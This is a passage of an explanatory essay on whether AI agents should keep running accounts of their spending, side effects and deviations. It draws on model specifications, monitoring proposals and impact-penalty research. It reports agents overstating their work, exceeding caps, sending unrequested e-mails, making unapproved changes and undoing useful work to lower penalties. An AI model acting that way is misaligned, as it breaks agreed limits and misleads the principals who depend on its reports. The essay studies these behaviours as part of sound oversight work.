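# Should AI agents keep and report a running account of their own cumulative impact?

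## What is a running account of an agent's impact?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools that act on the world. A running account of its impact is a cumulative record of what the agent has spent, what else it has changed, and where it has departed from its instructions. Whoever keeps the account updates it during the task, so the totals are available before the task ends. One proposal is for the agent itself to keep this account and report it to the people it works for.

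The proposal has become more pressing as agents run longer. *Long-running Agents* (2026) describes agents that make progress over hours, days or weeks, recover from failures and resume where they left off. People rarely watch every step of such a run, so most of what they learn about it comes from records, and it matters who wrote them and when.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers surround it with ordinary software called the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report from the United Nations University in Macau, describes how the model and harness work in a cycle. The harness assembles the instructions and the history of the work so far and passes them to the model. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular program with particular inputs, such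 as deleting one product listing from a shop's database. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, runs the program and adds the result to the history. The cycle then repeats with the longer history until the model stops or the harness reaches a step limit.

The model's text changes nothing outside the harness until the harness runs a tool call. The harness can therefore record every call that passes through it, regardless of what the model later writes about the work. An agent may also give part of the task to a sub-agent, a second agent that goes through the same cycle with its own tools.

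An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith use the word for those whose instructions the model should give weight to, as distinct from third parties, whose interests count but who give the model no orders. If an agent works for a shop, the owner is a principal, and a customer who receives an e-mail from the agent is a third party.

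A principal who does not want to approve every step has to agree limits in advance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls these limits the scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may use up or touch, and when it must stop and ask. It suggests recording the scope in a semi-structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. OpenAI has since replaced this version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the update lets users override the rule on controlling side effects, which they could not do before, but leaves the document similar overall.

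### An invented example: three days in a shop's catalogue

Suppose that a shop owner asks an agent to update the shop's online product catalogue over three days. The agent may spend up to $150 in total on outside services, such as image editing and translation, and it must ask before making any single charge above $50. The case is invented, and so are all its figures. A complete ledger of what happened would look like this:

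| Day | Event | Charge | Total so far | Approval needed for this charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside service | $38 | $38 | No |
| 1 | Outside service | $24 | $62 | No |
| 2 | Outside service | $41 | $103 | No |
| 2 | Outside service, bought by a sub-agent | $30 | $133 | No |
| 3 | Outside service | $36 | $169 | No |
| 1–3 | 60 listings deleted, 45 restored | – | – | – |
| 1–3 | 1,200 e-mails to customers, which nobody asked for | – | – | – |

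Spend is the money, or anything else with a price, that the agent uses up, such as the $38 charge on the first morning. A side effect is a change that the agent causes but that is not the goal of the task, such as the 1,200 e-mails. A deviation is an action that departs from the agent's instructions or limits. The $36 charge on day three is a deviation because it takes the total to $169, $19 over the cap. One event can belong to more than one category. The e-mails are also a deviation if the agreed scope excluded contact with customers.

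OpenAI's 2025 list of side effects includes purchases, sent e-mails, deleted files, delegation to sub-agents and even the generation of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and by which developers usually bill). A running account can still conveniently give money its own column, because dollars are easy to add up. Other effects are much harder to total. For example, 60 deletions and 45 restorations could count as an impact of 15 or 105.

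### The plan, the log and the report

An agent's run usually leaves several descriptions of the same work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, distinguishes three records. The stated plan is what the agent writes that it will do. The executed log, or action log, lists the tool calls the agent actually made. The self-report is the agent's final message to the user, describing what it did and what resulted. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the harness writes the log as the calls happen.

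The plan is the least useful of these for an account of impact. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had announced. How far they strayed from the plan did not predict whether the developer later had to change the agent's code. So at least in programming, it is normal for an agent to drop parts of its plan, and doing so is not a sign of trouble. A deviation here means a departure from what the principal asked for or allowed, so an agent can deviate even while following its own plan, if that plan ignored the cap.

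The report can differ from the log by omission, when it leaves out something the agent did, or by overstatement, when it claims more than the records establish. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent wrote that it had pushed its changes to the remote copy of the code. The log shows file reads, three edits and a status check, but no push. They do not treat such cases as lies, since the agent may have been describing a state it believed it had reached. Even so, a developer who relies on the message would wrongly assume that the remote copy has the changes.

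A log of calls can also leave out consequences. A single call to a mailing tool can reach 1,200 customers, but a log that holds only the call and the reply "success" doesn't show how many. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) tested this by varying what an automated judge of agent behaviour could observe. One version of the judge read the record of what the agent did, and another inspected the state of the environment afterwards. The two versions missed harm in different episodes. The shop's owner would therefore want to check the catalogue and the mail provider's delivery records as well as the log.

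### Who keeps the account, and when

An end-of-task report and a running account may contain the same entries, but the principal can use a running account before the task ends. With a report at the end of day three, however accurate, the shop owner would learn of the $169 in spending only after the money was gone. A running account would have shown $133 at the end of day two, $17 under the cap. The owner could then have raised the cap or told the agent to stop buying, and the agent could have asked before making the $36 charge. The e-mails also can't be recalled once customers have read them, but a running account that showed the first hundred might have prevented the rest.

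The records also differ in who writes them. A self-account is a record the agent writes itself, either during the work or at the end. An external ledger is a record of the agent's effects that someone else keeps, such as the translation service's bill, the owner's bank statement or the mail provider's delivery log. The action log is neither, because it comes from inside the system that runs the agent but the agent doesn't write it. Reconciliation means comparing two such records entry by entry and explaining every difference. Bookkeepers do this when they check a firm's books against its bank statement, and a principal could do it with the agent's total and the bill.

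Something other than the agent can therefore keep the running account. *Concordat* (2026) describes harness software that charges every model response and tool call against a budget and ends the run when any limited amount reaches zero. When one agent hands work to another, the software takes the second agent's allowance out of the first's, so that the two cannot spend the same money twice. The models do not have to remember anything. Such an account can still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent's honesty. The software does not include model prices, so the surrounding application has to supply the dollar amounts, and an earlier version accepted negative sums, which let an agent increase its own allowance by passing work on.

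A spending limit is not a running account. *AIP* (2026) describes a protocol that agents use to prove to one another that they have authority to act. One agent can authorise another to spend up to, say, 50 cents. *AIP* describes these budgets as ceilings, "not running balances". When an agent uses its authorisation, the protocol checks the declared ceiling but does not add up earlier spending. It records actual costs for later audit and leaves other software to enforce totals.

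### Why the total matters

In the catalogue example, each of the five charges passes the only check that applies to it, because the largest is $41 and the agent doesn't have to ask until a charge reaches $50. Together, the charges break the cap. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, call this pattern a cumulative sum violation. Their example is a purchasing agent with a limit of $100 per purchase and $250 per day, which makes three purchases of $90 each. They argue that a better check on single purchases would not help, because no single purchase contains the information that reveals the breach. Detecting it requires a total carried from one step to the next, however rarely such cases occur.

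A running total needs to be checked again when it changes. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an insurer whose rules send any account with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The first document shows $210,000 in losses, so the account passes. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but no manager sees the account because the check has already run. An account of an agent's impact has the same problem if the agent writes it once and then keeps acting.

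There is evidence that costs accumulate this way in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets, all from public bug reports on 21 software projects. In one typical pattern, an agent keeps retrying a failing step at a few cents per attempt, and no part of the system counts the attempts. The largest user-reported loss was about $2,150. The cases show that overruns recur across independent projects, but they don't provide an estimate of how common overruns are, because Khan searched for projects and reports that mentioned such problems.

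Delegation is another mechanism in Khan's catalogue. If several sub-agents draw on one budget at once, each can find enough money left because the others have not yet recorded their charges. Khan reproduced the fault with a carelessly written shared counter, which exceeded its cap in all 30 trials, while a properly locked counter never did. Even if each agent's total is correct, a group of agents may overspend together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents that respond to the same trigger. Each stays within its own limit of $50,000, but together they overdraw the company's shared limit of $250,000 by a factor of 2.4. Payment systems built for agents do not prevent this by themselves. Their authorisation rules constrain single transactions and do not capture cumulative spend, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents.

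A small omission from a total can also reverse the conclusion drawn from it. If the agent in the shop left out the $30 that its sub-agent spent, it would count $139 and could report in good faith that it had stayed under the cap. The usefulness of a self-account to the owner therefore depends on whether the agent can know that the total is $169, whether it will report that total and the 1,200 e-mails truthfully when both reflect badly on its work, and whether anyone can check the account against records that the agent did not write.

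## What have developers and researchers proposed?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both want agents to be open about what they have done. OpenAI's rules come closer to a running account because they include most of its parts, though not a cumulative total. AI governance researchers have often focused instead on records kept by the companies that run agents and by the services that agents use.

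### OpenAI's rules for agents

OpenAI added rules for agents to its Model Spec on September 12, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compares the agent to a consultant, who may act only within a scope of work agreed with the client. The October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec covers these rules in two sections, one on the scope of autonomy and one on side effects.

A product's design can fix the scope in advance, for example through a setting that lets a coding agent apply its changes directly. For more complicated tasks, the agent and the user negotiate the scope. In an example from OpenAI (2025), a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the model to book everything. The model first replies with a proposed scope, including a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks for corrections. Once they agree, the agent must stay within the scope even if going outside it seems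 better for the user. If it can't finish the task within those limits, it must tell the user and ask for a wider scope.

OpenAI suggests a record for the scope, called ScopeOfAutonomy, which would let the platform enforce the limits and audit the agent's work against them. OpenAI names five fields but does not define them. The table below fills them in for the invented catalogue job, assuming the owner had ruled out e-mails to customers. It also shows, beside each limit, what a running account would add at the end of day two.

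| Field | Limit in the shop's record | What a running account would add |
|---|---|---|
| allowed_tools | The shop's software, which can also send e-mail; image editing; translation | The tools used so far |
| latest_time | End of day three | One day left |
| max_cost | $150 | $133 spent, $17 left |
| tool_constraints | Ask before any single charge above $50 | Four charges, the largest $41 |
| additional_details | Do not e-mail customers | The e-mails sent so far, all of them deviations |

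The record's named fields hold limits but not the amount used so far. To enforce the $150 cap, the platform would have to add up the charges somewhere else.

Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. If the shop's owner set it to one day, the agent would need a new confirmation after spending $62 and again after spending $133. Each renewal would be a natural time to report, but the rule doesn't require a report, so the owner could confirm a new scope without seeing a spending figure.

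OpenAI counts creating sub-agents as a high-risk activity, along with hacking, deception, acquiring resources and self-modification, so an agent needs explicit permission to do it. An agent that delegates must make sure that its sub-agents, and any agents they use in turn, work under the same scope and obey later changes to it, including orders to stop. In the shop, the agent spent $139 and its sub-agent spent $30. If "the same scope" gives each of them a $150 cap, neither has broken it, even though they spent $169 together. The rule protects the owner only if they share a single $150 cap, which requires a common total like the one kept by the harness software in *Concordat*.

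The section on side effects tells the agent to keep them small, especially those it can't reverse, and to avoid lasting bad outcomes that the user might not have intended. OpenAI's list of side effects includes purchases, e-mails, deletions, changes to external documents, requests that carry the user's sensitive data, and expanded permissions. Much of the communication OpenAI describes happens before the agent acts. In its example, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional e-mails. In the approved reply, the agent offers to show the user the newsletters first and to archive the e-mails instead of deleting them.

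The advice closest to a running account concerns irreversible actions. Before taking one, the agent should prepare for the plan to fail or the system to shut down abruptly. OpenAI suggests making a backup, trying a dry run, and writing a note that documents the actions taken and how to reverse them or limit the damage. In the shop, the note might list the 60 deleted listings and the backup that contains them, which would help whoever had to repair the catalogue. But OpenAI offers the note as one of several possible precautions, doesn't say when to hand it over, and doesn't ask for a running total. The two sections also give little guidance on how an agent should report that it has already broken a limit, since they treat deviations as something to prevent.

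### Reporting mistakes

OpenAI's October 29, 2026 update to its Model Spec gives more attention to mistakes. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new section on human oversight, which says the model should make errors and risks visible and must not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that the model should flag any evidence of compromised oversight and must not use delegation to avoid a restriction. The update also groups the rules under five values. One is honesty and transparency, which covers what the model does as well as what it knows, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026).

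One of the new rules addresses overstatement about the model's memory of past conversations. Cornelißen explains that the model may not claim that something has been saved, deleted or forgotten unless it knows this. Applied to tool calls, the same standard would have barred the coding agent in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study from reporting a push that the log does not show.

Cornelißen mentions no running total or reporting timetable among the changes, and quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz quotes a rule, which users cannot override, that the model must treat its side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. Without this rule, an agent that treated its surroundings as a simulation might not report what it had done there.

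Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats reporting as part of good professional conduct. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do, how confident it is in its conclusions, and what mistakes it made. It also wants Claude to report rogue behaviour, its own or another AI's, without waiting for its principals to ask. During long tasks, when stopping for an answer would waste time, Claude should look for a way to ask its question and keep working, or make its choices clear and reversible.

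Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference has practical consequences for an account of impact. Anthropic's constitution directly addresses agents that have already gone wrong, which OpenAI's 2025 sections on agents barely cover. But it provides nothing like a max_cost field for software to check and sets no format or schedule for the reports.

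### Records that someone else keeps

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) start from the needs of society rather than those of one principal. They argue that governing agents requires visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. People who delegate to other people already rely on comparable arrangements, such as employers' performance reviews and shareholders' audits. Chan and colleagues consider three measures for agents, with the main responsibility falling on the deployer, the company that runs an agent and offers it to users, and some help coming from the services that the agent calls.

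The simplest measure is an identifier, which shows others that they are dealing with an agent and perhaps which one. It can be a short header on a request to another service. A fuller version, the agent card, can add the agent's goals and permissions and the people responsible for it. An identifier helps connect an effect with its cause, although it does not keep a total. If a customer complained to the shop's mail provider about the 1,200 e-mails, an identifier could show which agent had sent them.

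In real-time monitoring, software checks the agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks problems. Because the software has to decide at once, it is best suited to enforcing clear rules, such as limits on tools or caps on usage. Chan and colleagues also suggest flagging transactions above a certain amount, heavy use of computing power and large numbers of sub-agents. The deployer could then pause the activity until the user approves it, as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Monitoring does not require anyone to store the agent's activity, which matters to businesses that do not want a supplier to keep their data. However, the monitor does have to store a running total to enforce a cumulative cap.

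Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs for later use. The deployer can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while each service sees only its own dealings with the agent. A translation company, for example, would know what it had billed but not what e-mails the agent had handled. Chan and colleagues propose that logs could include how long the agent has run and how much computing power it has used so far, each a running total in a single unit.

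They also point out that some effects take a long time to appear. If a company asks an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most in the long term, any bias in its choices could go unnoticed for years. Logs may therefore have to outlast the agent, and if one agent takes over another's work, investigators may have to combine their logs. A self-account that ends with the task would also miss these effects.

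Detailed logs cost money to keep and take expertise to read. As agents do more on people's behalf, logs of the agents' activity also record more of those people's lives. Users can avoid a deployer's records by running a downloadable model on their own hardware. Chan and colleagues present their measures as options that need more study and do not call for companies to adopt them immediately.

Chan and colleagues suggest that some external logs might also include the agent's internal reasoning or its criticism of its own work. Such a log would show what the agent wrote and when, but not whether it was true.

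### How the designs differ

None of these proposals centres on a cumulative total of an agent's effects. More recent work such as *Concordat* does, but it has software keep the total. A simple counter of this kind was already in commercial use in November 2025, when OpenAI announced that its coding tool Codex would offer users a smaller, cheaper model once they had used 90% of a five-hour allowance.

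| Design | Who writes an entry | What triggers it | When a report is due | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented actions (OpenAI) | The agent | An irreversible action | No set time | The user, and others with authority to intervene |
| Honest reporting (Anthropic's constitution) | The agent | Completed work, a mistake or rogue behaviour | No set time, but unprompted for rogue behaviour | The agent's principals |
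| Real-time monitoring (Chan and colleagues) | Software run by the deployer or a service | A broken rule or an unusually large effect | At once | The deployer, who may ask the user or inform the authorities |
| Activity logs (Chan and colleagues) | Software run by the deployer or a service | An input or output, sometimes only a significant one | During an audit or after an incident | Deployers, services, investigators and regulators |
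| Budget counter (*Concordat*) | The harness | Every model response and tool call | No report needed, as the run ends at zero | The harness |
| Running self-account | The agent | Each charge, side effect or deviation | At agreed times or totals during the task | The principal |

The running self-account differs from the two companies' rules mainly in its timing. If a report is due at an agreed point, the principal can notice when it doesn't arrive. If the agent decides when to report, silence could mean that nothing went wrong or that the agent didn't report a problem.

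The designs can also be combined. The harness could fill in the amounts and the agent could explain them, so the principal would not depend on the agent's arithmetic.

### What the agent can add to a log

Suppose the shop's agent reports at the end of day two that it deleted 60 listings because they looked like duplicates, then restored 45 after finding they were different sizes of the same product. It has been e-mailing customers because it took "update the catalogue" to include announcing the changes. It expects to need another $36 for translation, which would exceed the cap.

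A list of tool calls shows the deletions and restorations but not whether the deletions or the restorations were the mistake, and it shows the e-mails but not the assumption behind them. Agents have to make such assumptions all the time. OpenAI, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, expects an agent to fill in details that its instructions leave out. The person who gave the instructions can't correct an assumption they don't know about, and often only the agent can report it.

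An agent's explanation helps less when the principal has written the limit down, because software can compare $169 with a cap of $150 without it. The explanation matters more when the agent departs from an unwritten intention, perhaps because the principal never imagined that updating a catalogue could involve e-mailing customers.

A self-account can also be short enough to read. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents, unlike human agents, can automatically produce detailed records of their activities, but that they work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. A shop owner is unlikely to read several thousand tool calls but might read a one-page account. The agent can also report the $36 charge before making it, whereas a bill arrives after the purchase.

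Having agents report their own impact may also protect privacy. Some deployers promise business customers not to log a model's inputs or outputs. An agent could send its account only to the principal, who would learn what happened without a supplier keeping a full record.

### Cost, noise and false reassurance

Writing the account uses some of the resources it is meant to track. The agent generates tokens to write each entry, and an entry that stays in the history makes every later cycle longer.

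A long account may also go unread. OpenAI warns that if users have to confirm trivial actions, they may start confirming everything out of habit. A report after every tool call could have a similar effect. Reporting only large effects could help, but the threshold has to apply to the total, since no single charge in the shop reached $50. If the agent reported each time its total passed another $50, it would report to the owner at $62 and at $103. If it also checked the total before buying, it would report again before the charge that exceeded the cap.

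False reassurance is a more serious problem. An owner who receives no account has a reason to check the bill, but may not bother after receiving a neat account showing $139. Chan and colleagues observe that people already trust some automated systems too much, and that users without the relevant expertise may not notice a malfunction. Those users would benefit most from a clear account, but they are also the least able to see what it leaves out.

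The same misunderstanding can also cause an agent both to deviate and to leave the deviation out of its account. In the report imagined above, the agent disclosed the e-mails as the result of an assumption. If it had treated them as an ordinary part of the job, it would have had no reason to list them as a side effect or a deviation. A self-account is therefore most useful for assumptions the agent knows it is making, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

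Fixed categories would help with this. OpenAI's list of side effects is based on the type of action, so sending an e-mail counts regardless of what the agent thinks the e-mail is for. If the shop's agent had to report every message it sent to anyone outside the business, it would have to include the 1,200 e-mails in its account, even if it had assumed the owner wanted them.

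## Which effects can be added up?

Money is easy to total because every charge is in the same unit. Tokens are nearly as easy, but their price varies by model, so an agent has to count each model's tokens separately or convert them to dollars. The baseline for a charge is also clear, because without the purchase the shop's owner would still have the money.

A side effect is a difference between the world as it is and the world as it would otherwise have been, so anyone who counts side effects has to decide what "otherwise" means. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of research on AI systems that change little around them, lists three things the count needs: a default world for comparison, a measure of how much a difference matters, and a model that predicts what an action will change.

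### The impact penalty

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Such an agent may break anything its reward does not mention, so researchers proposed subtracting a penalty for impact. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's goal as U = u − μR, where u is success at the task, R is the impact and μ is the weight given to impact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, apply the same idea at every step. The agent receives:

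r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the environment at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, r is the task reward, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows the action. The function d measures the agent's effects as the distance between sₜ₊₁ and the baseline state s′ₜ₊₁, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large, but it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

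A ledger doesn't need r or β, since it informs the principal and does not steer the agent, but it still needs a baseline and a distance.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which for the shop would be a copy of the catalogue from the first morning. But if staff updated 200 prices during the three days, a comparison with that copy would count all those updates as the agent's.

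An agent penalized for such differences also has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. The agent learned to take the dish off the belt with two of the three distance measures tested.

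The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can cause a different problem, as in a second example where a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break at the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as an impact at every later step. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

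The same could happen in the shop. Suppose its software was about to hide 30 listings that lacked photographs, and the owner asked the agent to add the photographs. Compared with the inaction baseline, the 30 listings that stay visible count as 30 changes. The agent could bring the count back to zero by hiding them, which would undo the work the owner wanted.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Under this baseline, taking the vase off the belt counts once, and putting it back doesn't reduce the total. But doing nothing for even one step can be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

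Some offsetting is also desirable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The paper concludes that existing baselines either allow both desirable and undesirable offsetting or remove both. A ledger therefore needs more than a baseline to distinguish an agent that reverses a change to repair damage from one that is undoing useful work.

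### How far from the baseline?

Every action changes countless details, most of them trivial. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, whose vote then decides an election. They don't want this to count as a high impact, because many other small events could have swung such a close vote. They propose choosing a very large number of measurable quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and asking how much the AI's presence changes their predicted probabilities. Lindner and colleagues note that later methods compare single courses of events rather than probabilities. With these methods, almost any action in a chaotic environment seems to have a large impact, so a strong penalty on impact stops the agent from acting at all.

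Another approach is to measure which states the agent has made harder to reach. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x. It equals 1 if the world is already in state y, falls with every step needed to get there, and is 0 if y cannot be reached. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90.

The most direct distance is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting from the actual state s back to the baseline s′. This reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability corrects this by considering every possible state:

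d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states in it. For each state x in S, the formula takes the loss of reachability compared with the baseline, counting any gain as zero, and then averages the losses. Breaking a second vase increases the distance because it also puts states in which that vase is whole out of reach.

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, considers goals instead of states. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

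PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the future reward the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. To make the penalty comparable across situations, Turner and colleagues can divide it by SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability to achieve the goals if it does nothing. The full reward is then:

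R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the two auxiliary goals are selling coats and printing a brochure, worth 10 and 8 if the agent does nothing. If deleting the coat listings reduces them to 4 and 7, the penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 10 + 8 = 18. With λ at 0.5, the deletion lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 × 7/18, or about 0.19.

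The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on makes every goal easier to achieve. The full method worked as intended in each of five small simulated worlds, even though the researchers had generated the auxiliary goals at random.

Neither formula is practical for a shop's ledger. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a catalogue of 1,000 listings, each either present or deleted, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner and colleagues' penalty to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from overseers such as smaller models, but it uses the penalty to choose actions, not to keep a total. The theory does suggest that a ledger should record, beside each change, whether anyone can still reverse it and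 what the principal can no longer do because of it.

### Measuring language-model agents

Recent studies of language-model agents mostly avoid the baseline problem by testing agents in systems that nobody else is using. The researchers save the state of a database, let the agent work, and compare the saved state with the new one. Since only the agent changes anything, the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. In a working shop they differ because the staff also make changes, and the owner would need the action log to identify which changes were the agent's.

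*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) used this method on 2,128 runs by nine models in a simulated company. One task involved a change that required approval from an advisory board. In the main confirmatory test, three models made unauthorised changes in 20 runs of this task. In 18 of those runs, the agent altered something other than the status field, such as the description or the closing notes. The original benchmark scored all 18 as successes because it checked only the status field and whether an incident had been reopened. A ledger would also miss such changes if its columns covered only what the task was about.

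### Gross and net

The shop's listings had 60 deletions and 45 restorations, so the gross figure is 60 deletions and the net figure is 15 missing listings. A ledger that records each action as it happens gives the gross figure, much like the stepwise baseline, while the net figure comes from comparing the catalogue before and after.

The gross figure would be the same if the agent had restored none of the 60 listings it deleted, though the owner would then be missing four times as many. The net figure omits the 45 listings that were deleted and later restored, even though customers could not buy those products in the meantime. An agent that deleted and restored the entire catalogue would show a net change of zero.

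Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured both gross and net loss. They gave four small language models tasks with hidden hazards in nine database systems, then tried to recover the lost data with each system's own tools. On Apache Cassandra with its default settings, agents lost protected rows in 62 of 432 trials, and recovery undid every loss. On ClickHouse, recovery reduced the number of trials with a loss from 68 to 17. ClickHouse ranked worst of the nine systems on gross loss and Cassandra fourth worst, but they were the best two on net loss.

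Net figures can also depend on how soon someone notices a loss. By default, ClickHouse can restore a dropped table only within 480 seconds. Kaya and colleagues attempted recovery within seconds of the mistake, but a shop owner who discovered the loss the next morning would have missed that default window. The ledger should therefore give the time of each deletion and any deadline for reversing it.

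Backups complicate the count further. Across the nine systems, 392 trials under default settings ended in permanent loss, but in 215 of them the agent destroyed only backup rows and the originals survived. In the shop, deleting the backup would not change the number of missing listings, but it could make the loss of the last 15 permanent.

The final state can also hide duplicate effects. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, scores an event log as well as the final state. Among other things, it tests whether agents duplicate effects when a tool's reply is ambiguous. If the shop's agent received no confirmation of a translation order and placed it again, the catalogue would look the same, but the owner could pay twice.

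Some entries should never cancel out. If the translation service refunded the $36 charge, net spending would fall to $133, but the agent would still have exceeded the cap without asking. Khurdi similarly distinguishes two kinds of irreversible damage. Some actions, such as sending a notification, cannot be undone with the available tools. Others change a field that is easy to reset, but resetting it does not change the fact that the agent acted without the required approval.

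### Delayed effects

An effect may not have happened yet when the account is due. Suppose the shop's agent sets a rule that removes any product unsold for 90 days. At the end of day three, the rule has removed nothing, so both the gross and net figures are zero.

In theory, the solution is to look ahead. Krakovna and colleagues simulate two futures, one in which the agent acts and then stays idle, and one in which it is idle from the start. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase breaks only in the first future, so the penalty includes it. Lindner and colleagues object that simulating an idle agent predicts the future poorly, because an agent that starts a jump and then goes idle cannot prepare to land. The shop would have the same problem if the agent planned to review the list of unsold products before the rule took effect.

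A ledger can more simply list the rule itself. Kaya and colleagues compare settings as well as data, including retention periods, after which a database automatically deletes old records. In one ClickHouse trial, the agent changed only a retention setting, and the database immediately began deleting older orders. The original record shows 64 protected rows lost, but a repeat of the same command showed 65, because the deletion was still running. For effects like these, the account should include the time of the count, and the entry should stay open until the process ends.

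### Effects that several agents share

Some effects cannot be attributed to a single agent. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that carry large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot causes no trouble, but several at once block human workers. Armstrong and Levinstein likewise warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact.

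If each agent's account counts the effects that would not have happened without that agent, the counts may not add up to the true total. Suppose a mail provider blocks the shop if it sends more than 1,000 messages in a day. If two agents send 600 each, the block would not have happened if either had sent nothing, so each account shows one block and the total is two instead of one. If three agents send 600 each, the block would have happened even if one of them had sent nothing, so each account shows none and the total is zero instead of one.

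The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the effect so that the shares always add up. It considers every order in which the agents could have joined in and averages what each one adds. This assigns half the block to each of two agents or a third to each of three. The number of combinations grows so quickly that Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider the method impractical for hundreds of agents. They instead calculate a score for each agent i:

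bᵢ = ½ (P* + ε + P − Pᵢ)

P is the penalty for the joint side effect, and P* is the largest possible penalty. Pᵢ is the lowest penalty that agent i could have achieved by changing only what it controls, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Agent i's blame is P multiplied by its share of the total score, bᵢ / Σb.

In a trial with two mobile robots, penalties based on this formula reduced the share of time spent in harmful states from about 40% to 10%. The formula is less convincing as bookkeeping. Suppose P and P* are both 10, and one agent could have prevented the whole effect and the other none of it. Their scores are 10 and 5, so the second agent still receives a third of the blame. The shares add up by construction, and a different formula would divide the same event differently.

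Both methods also require someone who can observe all the agents. The shop's agent cannot work out how much it contributed to the mail account being blocked if it doesn't know what the others sent. It can report its own 600 messages in its self-account, but the block belongs in a common ledger, recorded once with the names of all the agents involved.

### Effects with no common unit

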